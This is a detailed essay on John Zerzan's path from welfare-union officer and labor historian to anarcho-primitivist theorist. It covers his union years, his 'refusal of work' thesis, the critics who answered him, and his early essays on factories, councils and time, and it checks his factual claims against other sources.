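# John Zerzan: From Labor Historian to Anarcho-Primitivist Theorist

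## His education and his years as a union officer

John Zerzan (born 1943) is an American anarchist writer who lives in Eugene, Oregon. He began as a welfare caseworker and union officer in San Francisco, turned to labor history, and later became the best-known theorist of anarcho-primitivism. Anarcho-primitivists hold that domination began with civilization and people can live freely only by giving up agriculture, industry and mass society. Zerzan uses "civilization" to mean the order built on farming, division of labor and large settled societies, not culture or refinement in general.

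Much of Zerzan's theory depends on the concept of domestication, the taming of plants and animals, which he extends to human beings. In an interview with Jensen (1998), he defined it as "the attempt to bring free dimensions under control" and said that agriculture usually leads to more labor, less sharing, more violence and shorter lives. He did not count headhunters, cannibals or the Aztecs as evidence against hunter-gatherers, because they had all already taken up farming.

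He came to these views in the early 1980s, when he was about forty. In the Eugene Weekly profile *Don't We Live in a Utopia*, he describes his earlier career as an attempt to "do something about domination", after which the question became how much more to oppose. He had first opposed the Vietnam War, the welfare bureaucracy and the trade union.

Two terms from those years matter for what follows. A wildcat strike is one that workers begin without their union's approval or against its orders. The Situationists were a radical group centered in France, active from 1957 to 1972, who held that modern capitalism replaces lived experience with images. Ken Knabb, a Californian who took up their ideas, writes in the Bureau of Public Secrets' *Confessions of a Mild-Mannered Enemy of the State* that they played a key part in setting off the French revolt of May 1968.

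### The degrees

Zerzan gives the fullest account of his education in *Running on Emptiness*, his 2002 essay collection. He entered Stanford on a scholarship in the fall of 1961. Early in 1965 he found he could no longer concentrate, took a medical leave and spent some months at a small Benedictine college in Oregon. He then returned to Stanford for his last two terms and graduated in the spring of 1966 with a bachelor's degree in political science, a subject he calls "a monument to wasted time". He earned a master's in history from San Francisco State in 1972 and that fall enrolled for a doctorate at the University of Southern California, where he stayed until 1975.

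It is unclear whether Zerzan finished his doctorate. *John Zerzan papers*, the University of Oregon Libraries' current guide to its collection of his papers, states that he received a Ph.D. in 1975. (It also gives his birthplace as Woodburn, Oregon, where he grew up, but Zerzan says he was born in Salem.) An earlier version of the guide, preserved in the entry *Zerzan, John* in SNAC, an online directory of archives, says only that he "pursued" the degree for three years. *Profile of an Anarchist* (Dodge, 2010) likewise describes him as "pursuing a doctorate" and doesn't mention that he received one.

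Zerzan writes that he had worked as a teaching assistant for two years when, the day before his written qualifying exams, the department told him it would not renew the job. He passed the exams, then resigned with a flippant postcard to the chairman of his committee. He writes that he had never meant to become a professor. Those exams admit a student to candidacy, so if his account is right, he left before he could have received a doctorate. He had no obvious reason to hide one, and the conflict may well come from an editing slip at Oregon. In the older sentence he "received" the master's and "pursued" the doctorate, while the newer, shorter one uses a single verb for both. The better evidence is that he has no doctorate, though Southern California's own records could settle the point.

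### Politics before the union

Zerzan traces the start of his political life to a Stanford program in Florence in 1963. His Catholic faith was fading, and he was reading the Italian Communist Party's daily paper to improve his Italian. In a poor district of Naples, he was moved by the sight of an old man teaching a boy in the party's neighborhood hall. Back at Stanford, he took a seminar on Marxism and, in his last term, a colloquium on the Russian Revolution taught by Alexander Kerensky, the premier the Bolsheviks overthrew in 1917.

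The antiwar movement disappointed Zerzan early, or at least he came to think it should have. In 1965 he joined thousands of people marching from Berkeley toward the Oakland army depot, which shipped much of the material for Vietnam. Hundreds of police blocked the road at the city line. Speakers urged the crowd to continue anyway, and by his account it was ready to. Then the novelist Ken Kesey climbed onto the podium and played "Home on the Range" on a harmonica. The crowd's enthusiasm faded, and the march ended there.

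Years later Zerzan concluded that if the marchers had pushed on that evening, people would have been hurt and some might have died, but the government might have expected serious resistance at home and held back from all-out war. "In other words, we failed that night, and millions died." This is a large claim to base on one march, and he offers no evidence that anyone in Washington was watching. The passage is more useful as a guide to his politics. He came to regard peaceful demonstrations as ritual, and he credits the end of the war to the Vietnamese who fought and the American soldiers who refused to. In the late summer of 1966 he did present himself for arrest at a civil-disobedience protest and served 15 days in the Contra Costa County jail, but he never volunteered for arrest again.

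By then he had moved to Haight-Ashbury, the San Francisco neighborhood at the center of the hippie movement, where he was a "psychedelic Marxist", as he put it in his memoir. The hippies disappointed him too. At Easter 1967 the city rerouted buses off Haight Street to make room for sightseers' cars, and only a handful of residents turned out to block the traffic.

### How the union worked

Late in 1966, out of money, Zerzan took a job as a caseworker in the city's welfare department. The Social Services Employees Union (SSEU), which would occupy him for the next four years, was a few months old.

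The Social Services Employees Union (SSEU) grew out of a quarrel with Local 400 of the Building Service Employees International Union, which then represented the caseworkers. Cabins (2010) tells the story from the rebels' side in *No Paid Officials*, a history of the SSEU. Early in 1966 some caseworkers began to defend colleagues against summary dismissal and to collect grievances, including one about their cramped desks. They found a state regulation that required more space per worker, wrote letters of complaint to the city and state authorities, and gave them to Local 400, which did not send them. Its executive secretary, John Jeffrey, then scolded the workers for writing irate letters to administrators who were his friends. When they asked for a debate on representation, Jeffrey's supporters packed the meeting, and he pushed through measures that dissolved the welfare section, abolished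 its uncensored newspaper, *Dialog*, and barred its leaflets. About fifty workers walked out and formed their own union. The Labor Archives and Research Center's *San Francisco Social Services Employees Union records* dates the founding to July 14, 1966.

Zerzan remembers the union's beginning differently. In his account, the department fired a quiet caseworker named Donnelly at ten minutes to five on his last day before retirement, to avoid paying his pension. The old union refused to act, and a new one sprang up "virtually overnight". But Zerzan places the firing soon after his own arrival in late 1966, and the San Francisco Examiner's *Welfare workers picketing at social welfare headquarters* (1966), an entry in the newspaper's photograph files, records the SSEU already demonstrating outside the department on September 21. The firing therefore cannot have started the union, though it may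 have brought in members.

The union's members paid whatever dues they chose, or none, and nobody drew a salary for union work. Anyone could attend executive committee meetings, and every member present had a vote. Nonmembers also took part in decisions. Zerzan adds that members could create a post for whatever they wanted to agitate about and then run for election to it.

Burt Alpert, one of the members, explained the refusal to sign contracts in a 1968 leaflet that Cabins excerpts. Alpert compared two ways of getting a written guarantee from an employer. In the first, workers with a grievance petition, slow down, stop work or strike until management negotiates and issues a bulletin granting an improvement. The bulletin binds management, but the workers have promised nothing and can reopen the matter whenever they like. In the second, a negotiating committee signs a contract for one to four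 years, and the workers first pledge not to strike or take other action during that time. If management breaks the contract, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, who, according to Alpert, usually sides with management. Workers who still want redress then have to protest as they could have without a contract, except that they now have to contend with the administration, the contract and their own union.

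Alpert acknowledged that a contract might attract workers "not inclined to be active". The weak point of the SSEU's method was that it worked only while workers continued to apply pressure, whereas a contract protects even those who are inactive.

Nearly every morning for almost five years, a mimeographed leaflet lay on every desk in at least five welfare offices. More than a hundred workers wrote these leaflets. A worker would state a grievance, demand an answer, and report the answer, or the lack of one, in a new leaflet. Managers angered the other workers if they punished the writer and invited more complaints if they gave in. Members also protested in person. Fifty left work one morning to attend a Civil Service Commission hearing, and they received reprimands but won the right to send five representatives in future. In the late summer of 1968, 25 workers sat in the department's administrative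 offices for four hours to protest impending layoffs. They received suspensions of five to ten days, and the department withdrew the layoffs.

Alpert listed strikes among the workers' weapons, and the union never signed away the right to use them, yet the Labor Archives and Research Center describes the SSEU as opposed to strikes and to any insubordination that could get a member fired. By the 1970s, this stance put some members in an awkward position, because a rival union, Local 535 of the Service Employees International Union, called a strike every year around the time of salary talks. SSEU members who regarded the strike as a recruiting ritual had to decide whether to cross their colleagues' picket lines.

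The worst fight came in 1968. Members of the Progressive Labor Party, a Maoist group, had taken jobs in the department and won editorial control of *Dialog*. They joined Local 400's supporters and others in demanding that the SSEU enter the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sign a contract, and let editors screen the newspaper. In September the membership rejected these demands by more than two to one, but the union had lost active members because of the months of argument.

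About 200 people kept the SSEU going at its peak. Cabins attributes its decline to exhaustion, because the members had drawn their energy from believing they belonged to a wider social movement, and that belief became hard to sustain in the 1970s. Meanwhile, Local 535, backed by a national union, campaigned for exclusive bargaining rights. The last issue of *Dialog* appeared in 1975, and the SSEU held its last official meeting in 1976.

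### Zerzan as an officer

Zerzan states that he was vice-president in 1967 and president in 1968, which would mean he led the union during the fight with Progressive Labor. Other biographical accounts put each office a year later, and the published descriptions of the union's history and files do not settle the question. Cabins never mentions him. The Labor Archives and Research Center's *Social workers separation of services* names three one-time presidents, Alpert, Stewart Serman and Roger Altman, but not Zerzan. Its list is of people whose letters are in the files, so the omission proves little. The University of Oregon's archivists call him an organizer and officer from 1967 to 1970, and hostile witnesses, discussed below, treated him as a leader in 1971. It is reasonably safe to say that he held office, but the exact years rest on his memory.

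Zerzan wanted more than desk space. He and his allies hoped to destabilize the welfare system from inside and to join forces with the people who depended on it. Welfare recipients did support them once, when scores turned up at City Hall and saved the job of a militant whom the department wanted to fire. But the alliance mostly failed to form. Zerzan's explanation is that the caseworkers had misunderstood their own role as paid agents of the government and gave their clients no convincing reason to side with them.

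Zerzan writes that the SSEU constantly exposed welfare policy as a means of controlling the poor, but Cabins, the union's historian, found little or nothing of the kind in its publications. Cabins suspected that the satisfaction of getting people their benefits had kept most members from seeing welfare this way. Zerzan partly concedes the point when he says that the union, lacking "an explicit critique of the overall setup", could play only a reformist part. Perhaps he and his friends held this critique more than the union as a whole did.

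During most of these years he believed that only people with jobs had any leverage on society, and that street fighting, however brave, missed the point. Organizing wore down this belief. He came to think that an organizer tries to get people to do things without telling them the full program behind the request. Without a radical program, he reasoned, the work is mere reform, but if the organizer has one and keeps it back, "how can the organizing activity not be seen as inherently manipulative?" The obvious way out is to state the program openly and let people accept or reject it. This openness drew him to the Situationists when he discovered them around 1970. He also liked their attacks on every variety of the left, though he did not accept all their theses.

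By then, Marxist parties had little to offer him. He had thought of the SSEU as a "third way" between complicit unions and authoritarian Marxism, and the Progressive Labor episode must have hardened that view. He later told Eugene Weekly that the period's movements had been too liberal and not militant enough, a criticism that fits the marches and the hippies better than the union. In the 2002 essay, he objects to organizing on grounds of honesty.

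### The open letter

Contradiction, a Berkeley group that shared the Situationists' main theses without belonging to their organization, did not return Zerzan's admiration. The group had six members and lasted from December 1970 to September 1972, according to the Bureau of Public Secrets' *Bureau Prehistory*. Zerzan had been writing to them, had sent them a critique of "revolutionaries" and had asked for their poster, a comic strip called *Bureaucratic Comix*. After an argument in person they walked out on him, and in April 1971 they handed out 150 copies of their *Open Letter to John Zerzan* (1971) at a meeting of his union. They also put the poster up on the wall of the union hall.

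They accused him of reading revolutionary theory for excitement while his daily work helped capitalism run more smoothly. They argued that each grievance diverted workers' energy into pleading over bureaucratic inefficiency, and each concession taught the administration how to reform itself. This would produce a self-adjusting "cybernetic welfare state". In their view, leaders like Zerzan supplied advice and materials so that class conflict could continue forever as debate and compromise, without real change. "Your game, Zerzan, is to have everyone participate in his own alienation," they wrote. They called instead for workers' councils, through which workers hold power directly, without mediators, and cited Kronstadt in 1921, Spain in 1936 and Hungary in 1956. They also demanded an end to wage labor.

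The letter's charge of hierarchy seems weak, since the union had voluntary dues, unpaid officers and an open vote. Its complaint about grievances is stronger, because the SSEU's victories were management bulletins and rescinded layoffs, and the welfare department did not change. Zerzan made much the same criticism in 2002, when he called the union reformist. It is unclear whether the letter led him to that view. He dates the Situationists' influence to about 1970, and by April 1971 he had already started graduate school. Knabb, who belonged to Contradiction, later added a note to the letter dismissing Zerzan's anarcho-primitivism as a "flip from one simplistic ideology to another".

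### Back to history

The University of Oregon's archivists say he returned to study in 1970, but Zerzan says he began at San Francisco State early in 1971, as his time with the union ended. He says he returned because he wanted to continue his research and writing, and because of an "aversion to work". He was already writing about unions, which he had come to see as partners of business and the state that used binding contracts and bureaucratic rules to hold workers to wage labor. At the time, newspapers were full of reports of absenteeism, sabotage and wildcat strikes. Graduate school gave him time for the subject, and the journal *Telos* published his essay on it in 1974.

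The University of Oregon Libraries also credit him with work in several anarchist collectives after 1970, including Slingshot and Upshot, and list their targets as urban gentrification, corporate greed, social control and industrialization. Upshot may have been too small to call a collective. Zerzan says it was a name he printed on flyers in Los Angeles in the mid-1970s, above a post office box address in Echo Park, and that one or two other people sometimes helped. He took the idea partly from the Situationists' pamphlets and partly from the leaflets that SSEU members used to leave on every desk, and he was still putting out flyers after he moved back to Oregon in 1981.

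## The refusal of work: his labor history and its critics

*Telos* published Zerzan's essay *Organized Labor versus "The Revolt Against Work"* in 1974. It treated the absenteeism, quitting, sabotage and wildcat strikes of those years as a refusal of work, meaning resistance to wage labor itself rather than bargaining over pay.

Zerzan argues that workers resent their lack of control over the job more than their pay, and that unions give up that control in exchange for wages and benefits. When workers' anger builds, he says, the union and the company let them vent it through an official strike that leaves the work unchanged. Workers who want to change the work therefore end up fighting the union as well as the employer.

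Zerzan returns most often to the workers' grievance over the speed-up, a rise in the pace of work without a matching rise in pay or staff. In 1955 Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), announced a new contract with General Motors (GM) that did nothing to limit the speed-up, and over 70 percent of GM's workers promptly struck. Zerzan also uses the testimony of Bill Watson, who spent 1968 in an auto plant near Detroit. Watson reported that after management and the union both ignored the workers' suggestions for improving the product, inspectors and assemblers organized sabotage together, until stacks of rejected motors left people hardly any room to move. This is some of Zerzan's best evidence that workers wanted control, since these workers evidently had their own ideas about how to build the motors.

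Zerzan quotes a St. Louis Teamster who said that unions gave up control over the job "in exchange for cash and fringe benefits". An industrial consultant to GM said that higher pay wasn't all the workers wanted, but "it's all they can get".

Zerzan's main example of a strike as a safety valve is the UAW's 67-day walkout at GM in the fall of 1970. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that both sides saw a need for it, because a long strike would give frustrated workers "an escape valve" and wear down their expectations. According to Zerzan, the negotiators began by dropping every demand about job conditions, and GM lent the union $23 million a month during the strike.

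This account seems too simple in light of the union's own files. By late September its locals had submitted 38,358 demands, nearly 15,000 of them about working conditions, and 70 locals had still not settled when the national negotiators reached a deal in November. GM lost more than $1 billion in profits, a large loss for a staged strike. Zerzan's view of the outcome is better supported. The union won higher pay, earlier retirement and uncapped cost-of-living raises, while GM kept its right to run the plants as it chose.

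Zerzan cites workers who defied their unions. During the wildcat postal strike of March 1970, New York letter carriers hanged their local president in effigy. At a Chrysler plant in Detroit in 1973, union officers carrying baseball bats and clubs gathered at the gates to send wildcat strikers back to work.

His statistics are less dramatic. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps settle labor disputes, recorded that union members rejected 8.7 percent of the contracts it worked on in 1964, 10 percent in 1965, 11 percent in 1966 and 14.2 percent in 1967. The rate then settled at about 12 percent. The increase was real, but it ended before most of the events he describes, and members still accepted nearly nine contracts in ten. Some of those who voted no may simply have wanted more money.

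Zerzan also notes that about a third of work stoppages in 1968, and almost two-fifths in 1972, took place while a contract was in force. Most contracts forbade such strikes, so he reads the increase as defiance. However, UAW contracts allowed strikes over local matters such as line speed, so some of these stoppages, including the one at Lordstown, had the union's approval.

### Lordstown

The GM complex at Lordstown, Ohio, became a national symbol of discontent at work. Zerzan gives it a paragraph. *In the heart of the heart of the country* (Herman, 2009), first published in 1975, gives a much fuller account that draws on conversations with workers and managers there. Herman is as hostile to the union as Zerzan is, so their differences over facts have no obvious political motive.

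In the fall of 1970, GM converted the plant to make the Vega, a small car meant to compete with Japanese imports. It then sped up the line from 60 cars an hour to 100, which left each worker 36 seconds per operation. During 1971 absenteeism rose, workers let cars go by unfinished, and some damaged them. In October the General Motors Assembly Division, a management team that specialized in efficiency, took over the plant. It laid off close to 300 people, gave their tasks to those who remained, and tightened discipline. A 2019 LaborPress retrospective puts the cuts at more than 500 jobs. Workers filed over 5,000 grievances in a few months, and many kept to their old pace. Managers responded by sending them home early, which cut their pay.

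Zerzan says the line ran almost twice as fast after the new managers arrived. Herman's figures show an increase of two-thirds, which he dates to before the takeover.

It is harder to establish how much sabotage there was. GM alleged it repeatedly and, according to The New York Review of Books, offered $5,000 for information about a fire in the line's electrical controls. Herman lists damaged motors, slashed seat covers and ripped-out wiring, and the union local handed out leaflets telling members to stop, so some sabotage certainly happened. But a car could also leave the line defective because workers hadn't had time to finish it. Time's *Sabotage at Lordstown?* reported that the local told the press GM was shipping defective Vegas, which GM denied.

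Zerzan writes that, by some estimates, as many as 500,000 cars were deliberately disabled between December 1971 and March 1972. That figure is impossible. At 100 cars an hour, the line would have made fewer than 300,000 cars in total even if it had run day and night for all four months, and it stood idle for most of March.

Zerzan correctly reports that 97 percent of those voting on February 1, 1972, chose to strike. That figure is less significant than it seems, because 96 percent of the workers at Lordstown's Chevrolet plant had voted for the national strike in 1970. The 85 percent turnout is more significant, since Herman says that 40 percent was considered good for a union vote.

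The strike began on March 5 and lasted about three weeks. The union had promised members a fight over working conditions, but in bargaining it asked for the return of about 300 workers and some small rule changes. GM took the workers back but did not slow the line. Only about 40 percent of members voted on whether to return, and 70 percent of those voted yes. Gary Bryner, the local's 29-year-old president, called the result a "total victory", yet he also told Herman that "we set out to change nothing in the strike". Members greeted him with catcalls when he walked through the plant.

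All of this fits Zerzan's theory of the official strike very well, but one of Herman's stories does not. When the fans broke down and the temperature reached about 110 degrees, a worker proposed that everyone sit down for an hour. The others asked whether the union was behind the idea, and when he said no, they told him to forget it. They had little faith in the union, but they would not risk their jobs without its protection.

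Zerzan also misdates the strike at GM's plant in Norwood, Ohio, which he says ran from April to September 1971 and lasted 174 days. Herman says it began in April 1972 and lasted 172 days. Zerzan's own account requires the 1972 date, since he complains that the union sent Lordstown out first and Norwood later. In October 1972, Workers Vanguard, a left-wing newspaper, called Norwood the longest GM strike in history. The wrong year looks like a slip and doesn't affect Zerzan's argument. His figure of 500,000 cars is more serious, because it makes the sabotage look like something close to an uprising.

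### Taylorism

Lordstown was an extreme case of Taylorism, Frederick Taylor's system of dividing jobs into timed, routine tasks planned by management. In *Unionism and Taylorism* (1976), Zerzan argues that employers adopted the system mainly to take control from skilled workers, who knew more about production than their managers did, and only secondarily to raise output. He also argues that the standard histories, in which American unions opposed Taylorism before the First World War and embraced it afterward, confuse unions with workers. In his account, workers opposed it all along, while union leaders had already signed contracts that left work methods to management.

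His test case is the government arsenal at Watertown, Massachusetts. In 1911 a man with a stopwatch began openly timing the foundry workers. They petitioned against this and walked out when management rejected the petition. A molder later told a congressional committee that they had had no contact with any union official. The machinists' union announced its opposition after the strike, which Zerzan attributes to fear of a rival organization that was taking its members.

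Zerzan makes a good case that the walkout was spontaneous, but the men who walked out belonged to unions. His claim that the union did nothing is true only if "the union" means its officials and not its members. That distinction is odd coming from him, since he had helped run a union where every member at a meeting had a vote. He even quotes Burt Alpert, his old colleague there, on how modern unions bargain away workers' control over the quality of their work.

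### Charles Reeve's objections

By 1976 *Fifth Estate*, a radical newspaper in Detroit, was regularly printing essays by Zerzan, some written with Paula Zerzan. That December it ran a translation of Reeve's French critique, *The "Revolt Against Work" or Fight for the Right to be Lazy* (1976). Reeve was as hostile to unions and wage labor as the Zerzans were. They called him a councilist, meaning someone who wants workers to run existing industry through elected councils.

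The Zerzans replied in March 1977 with *"Revolt Against Work" or the End of Leftism?*, which is short and mostly abusive. Peter Rachleff had already given a more careful answer in Fifth Estate's *Anything new in the "Revolt Against Work"?* (1977).

Reeve complained that Zerzan relied on the "thoughts of the American ruling class" and said little about how workers saw their struggles. The Zerzans called this "too goofy to merit serious comment", but added one reasonable argument, that companies would hardly be trying out so many worker-participation schemes if they had no problem to solve. Reeve's criticism is a little unfair to the 1974 essay, which draws on Watson and on Studs Terkel's interviews with workers. But managers who complain about lazy employees are not neutral witnesses, especially when they need to explain poor productivity.

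Reeve also denied that any of this was new. American and European radicals had practiced and promoted sabotage since about 1900, and by the late 1920s some of them were lamenting that it had become private revenge. The Zerzans did not answer this objection, but Rachleff did. He argued that in the early 1900s unskilled workers had used sabotage because they could not afford to miss a day's pay, while skilled workers, who had savings and scarce abilities, had skipped work or quit. By the 1970s, he said, semi-skilled machine operators were doing all three. The distinction is plausible, but he offers no figures to support it.

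The main disagreement was over absenteeism. Reeve thought it left workers isolated at home and often meant only that they had a second job. He also thought it depended on unemployment insurance and welfare, and predicted that the "myth of absenteeism as a radical form of struggle" would collapse once governments cut these benefits. Rachleff replied that workers often organized their absences. Pittsburgh bus drivers, for example, took days off in turn so that each could earn overtime covering for the others. He added that absenteeism in the auto plants had not fallen as unemployment rose, and the Zerzans had cited a July 1975 Wall Street Journal report to the same effect. These reports suggest that people don't stop missing work as soon as jobs become scarce, but they don't refute Reeve's prediction, because the benefits were still in place and Rachleff himself says they made it easier to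 take time off.

Reeve explained Lordstown in economic terms. Falling profits had driven GM to spend heavily on machinery and break the work into still smaller tasks, which provoked the workers. In Herman's account, which supports Reeve's, GM's profit rate and sales were down, imports were growing, and the company had to justify the money it had spent on the plant. The Zerzans did not respond to this either. They could have conceded it with little damage to their argument, since why GM sped up the line is a separate question from why workers fought back.

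The Zerzans accused Reeve of denying that the revolt existed and of saying that workers lacked the necessary "mental qualities". He had said neither, and wrote that collective action creates the mental qualities needed to get rid of capitalism. But he did call sabotage and absenteeism signs of weakness, and he wanted a revolution that would put bosses, police and "other parasites" to productive work. The Zerzans saw this as the old work ethic in radical form. *Fifth Estate*'s editors had some sympathy with the Zerzans and also found Reeve's conclusions authoritarian.

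Reeve, however, had found a contradiction in Zerzan's position. He asked why staying away from production should be the critical form of workers' struggle if they wanted to take it over.

### From control to withdrawal

Zerzan resolved the contradiction by giving up the idea of taking over production. The 1974 essay had ended with workers striving to "take their work lives into their own hands". The British group Solidarity printed it with a sequel as *Trade unionism or socialism*. In the sequel, Zerzan called for an openly "anti-union" politics but still wrote of workers losing their autonomy on the job. Solidarity wondered how such a politics would apply to people in a sweatshop with no union. Rachleff had meanwhile argued that nobody could want to run the existing factories, because capital had shaped the work itself. Zerzan was moving toward the same view, and in "Industrialism and Domestication"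 he traced the problem back to the first factories.

By the time of *Anti-Work and the Struggle for Control* (1982), Zerzan saw managers as the ones struggling for control, while workers were simply withdrawing. He collected reports of burnout, lateness, theft and drinking on the job, along with absenteeism that cost GM more than $1 billion. He argued that companies had turned to worker participation because giving orders no longer worked. Union officials were helping to run such programs at about 100 auto plants. He thought the programs would struggle because they depended on participation, and people were already withdrawing from voting and paying taxes as well as from work.

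This theory is harder to test than the earlier one because Zerzan counts so much as evidence for it, including allergies, industrial accidents and teenage unemployment. He attributes the unemployment largely to young people rejecting low-skill jobs, but he was writing during a severe recession, when many teenagers could not have found a job even if they had wanted one.

Tim Luke agreed with Zerzan that people were avoiding work but drew the opposite conclusion. *Fifth Estate* reprinted his response from *Telos* in *Discussion on Anti-work* (1982), with replies from Zerzan and from Bob Brubaker, a member of its staff. Luke argued that employers had stripped jobs of skill and compensated workers with higher pay and abundant consumer goods. People had learned to look for satisfaction in leisure, and the economy now needed them more as buyers than as producers. He concluded that someone who skips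 a shift "to play 'Space Invaders'" is behaving as a good consumer should.

In his reply, Zerzan denied that he had ever described a working class trying to expropriate the capitalists. He said his article "simply depicts the progressive evacuation of the work role". He asked who would build and service the robots that Luke expected to replace workers, and argued that consumption was breaking down too, citing the growth of shoplifting, looting, arson and vandalism. Arson and vandalism may be attacks on property, but most shoplifters want the goods, which is Luke's point.

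Luke gives no evidence that people missed work to enjoy themselves, and accounts from Lordstown complicate his theory. Workers there told Herman that they stayed for the money, and one described a colleague weighed down by payments on a house, a car and furniture. Consumption did tie these workers to the system, but through debts that made it harder to miss a day. Brubaker defended Zerzan but was less sure than him about where the refusal of work would lead. He wrote that it would probably be defeated if it stayed as incoherent as it was.

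### The forecasts and the strike record

Zerzan had expected a revolution, not just a change in attitudes. In January 1976 Fifth Estate published "The Decline and Fall of Everything", in which he and Paula Zerzan gathered reports of vandalism, child suicide, teenage drinking, low voter turnout and student loan defaults. They concluded that "a break-up of the deepest sort is nearing" and that nihilism was advancing as the prelude to total revolution. They gave no date and did not explain how misery would turn into revolt, when suicide and heavy drinking are at least as likely to leave people unable to rebel.

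He continued in this vein with a 1976 collection called *Breakdown* and a 1980 essay, "The Promise of the '80s". In Fifth Estate's *Intro to Zerzan* (1980), the editors found his evidence so extensive that one could conclude little else than that the country's rulers could not go on governing as they had. By 2005, in *Examining Zerzan*, the paper was referring to his "Cassandra-like predictions of imminent collapse". (Cassandra, of course, was right.)

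Large strikes became rare instead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 424 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 1974, 187 in 1980 and only 5 in 2009. The number was back up to 33 in 2023 and 31 in 2024, still less than a tenth of the 1974 level.

Zerzan could answer that most of these were official strikes, which he had always dismissed as ritual. But in 1974 he cited the high number of strikes as a sign of revolt, and he thought unions were holding that revolt back. Unions' share of the workforce fell from 24 percent in 1980 to 16.8 percent in 1989. If he was right, workers should have become harder to control as the unions weakened. Shit-Fi's *Searchin' to Destroy*, a later critique of a flyer he wrote against a 1978 punk benefit for striking coal miners, argues similarly that unions have lost most of their power and can no longer be called the chief enforcer of wage labor.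 The decline of unions isn't a clean test of his view, because strikers also faced harsher opponents in those years. In 1981, for example, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers.

The strike figures leave out most of what Zerzan meant by the refusal of work. They omit a wildcat strike by 50 people in one department, and the Bureau stopped tracking smaller stoppages in the early 1980s. They also exclude people who call in sick, work slowly, steal or leave a bolt loose. Nobody has a reliable long-run count of sabotage, so his claim that it was growing is almost impossible to check. Quitting is easier to measure. In the Bureau's current survey, which began in 2000, quits fell sharply during the recession of 2008 and 2009 and reached a record in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of workers, which is consistent with Reeve's argument.

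## From factory discipline to agriculture, time and language

While Zerzan was collecting evidence that workers were refusing work, he and Paula Zerzan also asked how employers had originally got people to accept it. Zerzan and Zerzan (1977) argue in *Industrialism & Domestication* that English employers built factories mainly to tame a rebellious working class. (A 1982 letter to Fifth Estate dates the essay to April 1976.) "Domestication" here still meant taming workers. Over the next decade Zerzan traced the process back to farming, and then to time, language, number and art.

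### Factories and machines

Before the factories, most English textile workers worked at home. Merchants supplied the raw material and sold the finished cloth but could not supervise the people who made it. Weavers set their own hours, often worked a short week, and kept some of the material for themselves. They also rioted. In 1738, after a Wiltshire clothier cut their rates, weavers broke into his house, drank as much of his wine as they could, destroyed his materials, and made every clothier in Melksham promise to pay fifteen pence a yard.

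Factories put such people under one roof, with overseers and fixed hours. The Zerzans quote the historian N.S.B. Gras, who thought employers set up central workshops "purely for purposes of discipline". They also point to Richard Arkwright, the cotton manufacturer often called the founder of the factory system. The historian Paul Mantoux considered the discipline in Arkwright's mills his most original achievement. Factory discipline took decades to impose. One hosiery manufacturer told a parliamentary committee that he had given up because his men would not keep regular hours, and in 1800 spinners were still missing from the factories on Mondays and Tuesdays. By 1819, however, the reformer Francis Place could say that 100,000 people might gather in industrial Lancashire without a riot, where a crowd of 500 had recently been dangerous.

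The Zerzans use this history to argue against Marx, who wrote in 1846 that the way people use machinery is "totally distinct from the machinery itself". If he was right, workers could take over the factories and run them for their own ends. The Zerzans reply that the discipline came with the machines, so it would continue under socialism.

The Zerzans make a strong case that employers wanted discipline, but they treat only briefly employers' desire for cheaper cloth and bigger markets. It is less clear that the machines themselves were to blame. In 1779 rioters destroyed hundreds of weaving and spinning devices that were too large for use at home. They complained that the large machines were in the hands of the rich, while the small ones were "in the Hands of the Poor". They evidently cared about who owned a machine, which was Marx's point, as well as how big it was.

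Chris Dugan, a reader in Denver, used the essay against Zerzan's own side in a 1982 letter. He reasoned that if capitalists had deliberately designed the factory to control people, the fault lay with the capitalists, and a free society could design something better. Zerzan's reply distinguished tools from machines. He said machines bring division of labor, which diminishes the individual and gives power to specialists. He still spoke well of people growing their own food and denied that anyone was offering foraging as "an exact formula", so in mid-1982 he had not yet ruled out all farming. Both letters appear in Watson's *Introduction to the Origins of Primitivism Set* (2010), a collection of Fifth Estate texts.

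### The case against councils

Zerzan's view of machines also explains his hostility to councilism, the position he had accused Reeve of holding. He listed his reasons in *Objections to Councilism* (1988). In a note above the list, Fifth Estate's editors gave the main argument, which is that large-scale production needs large-scale coordination. A car plant depends on steel, electricity and parts arriving on time, so anyone who keeps the plant also has to keep an apparatus that makes decisions for thousands of people, even if its members are elected.

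Zerzan added that nobody can plan a free society in advance without closing off more radical possibilities. He wrote that anarchy means no rule, so rule by councils isn't anarchy. Councils exist to direct industrial production, which he wanted to dissolve, and they would keep people in the role of worker, which he thought people were already refusing. He also considered being represented "a humiliation" and said that delegates had always led to bureaucracy, even when members could recall them. He restated the case in *Five Theses on Workers Councils* (1994), where he called for a world that "doesn't need running".

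Zerzan's evidence about delegates is weak. He cites "all trade union history", but his own union in San Francisco sent representatives to hearings without developing a bureaucracy. That union was small, though, and did not have to coordinate anything as large as a power grid. The editors' point about scale is the better argument. Councilists can answer that coordinating a power grid is different from ruling people, but they still have to explain what happens to a town that refuses to cooperate.

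### The move to Eugene

The weavers of 1738 already had employers, and the Zerzans acknowledged that capitalist relationships also defined the period before the factories. The origin of domination therefore had to lie further back, and a return to cottage weaving would not have been enough to end it.

Zerzan told Eugene Weekly that in the fall of 1981, just after moving back to Oregon from California, he was in the University of Oregon library looking into a question posed by the philosopher Herbert Marcuse: "Is there a possibility of redeeming the past?" His reading led him to Mircea Eliade, a historian of religion who wrote about a mythical "no-time" at the creation of the world, before time existed. Eliade described it as something people longed for. Zerzan wondered whether they had once actually lived that way, and he turned to anthropology to find out.

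In the late 1960s the anthropologists Richard Lee and Marshall Sahlins had begun to revise the accepted picture of hunter-gatherers, arguing that they worked little and had enough. Sahlins called theirs "the original affluent society". Zerzan took this as evidence that people had lived for most of their history without bosses or government. He then wrote a series of essays on origins to explain what had ended this way of life. The writer Bob Black once described him as basically a religious thinker in search of the original sin. Zerzan concedes in his memoir that there is some truth in this, especially for these essays.

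### The essay on time

The earliest of them, *Beginning of Time, End of Time* (Fifth Estate, 1983), opens by asserting that "self-existent time was the first lie of social life". Zerzan makes a historical claim, that people once lived without time, and a causal claim, that time led to domination. The two claims need different evidence, but he often treats them as one.

Zerzan accepts that early people noticed intervals and could tell morning from evening. But he says they had no idea of time as an abstract thread that runs on by itself and links all events, so they lived in a continuous present. He finds traces of this in the Pawnee, whose life one scholar said had "a rhythm but not a progression", in the Nuer of East Africa, who have no separate concept of time, and in the Hopi, whose language he says makes no reference to past, present or future.

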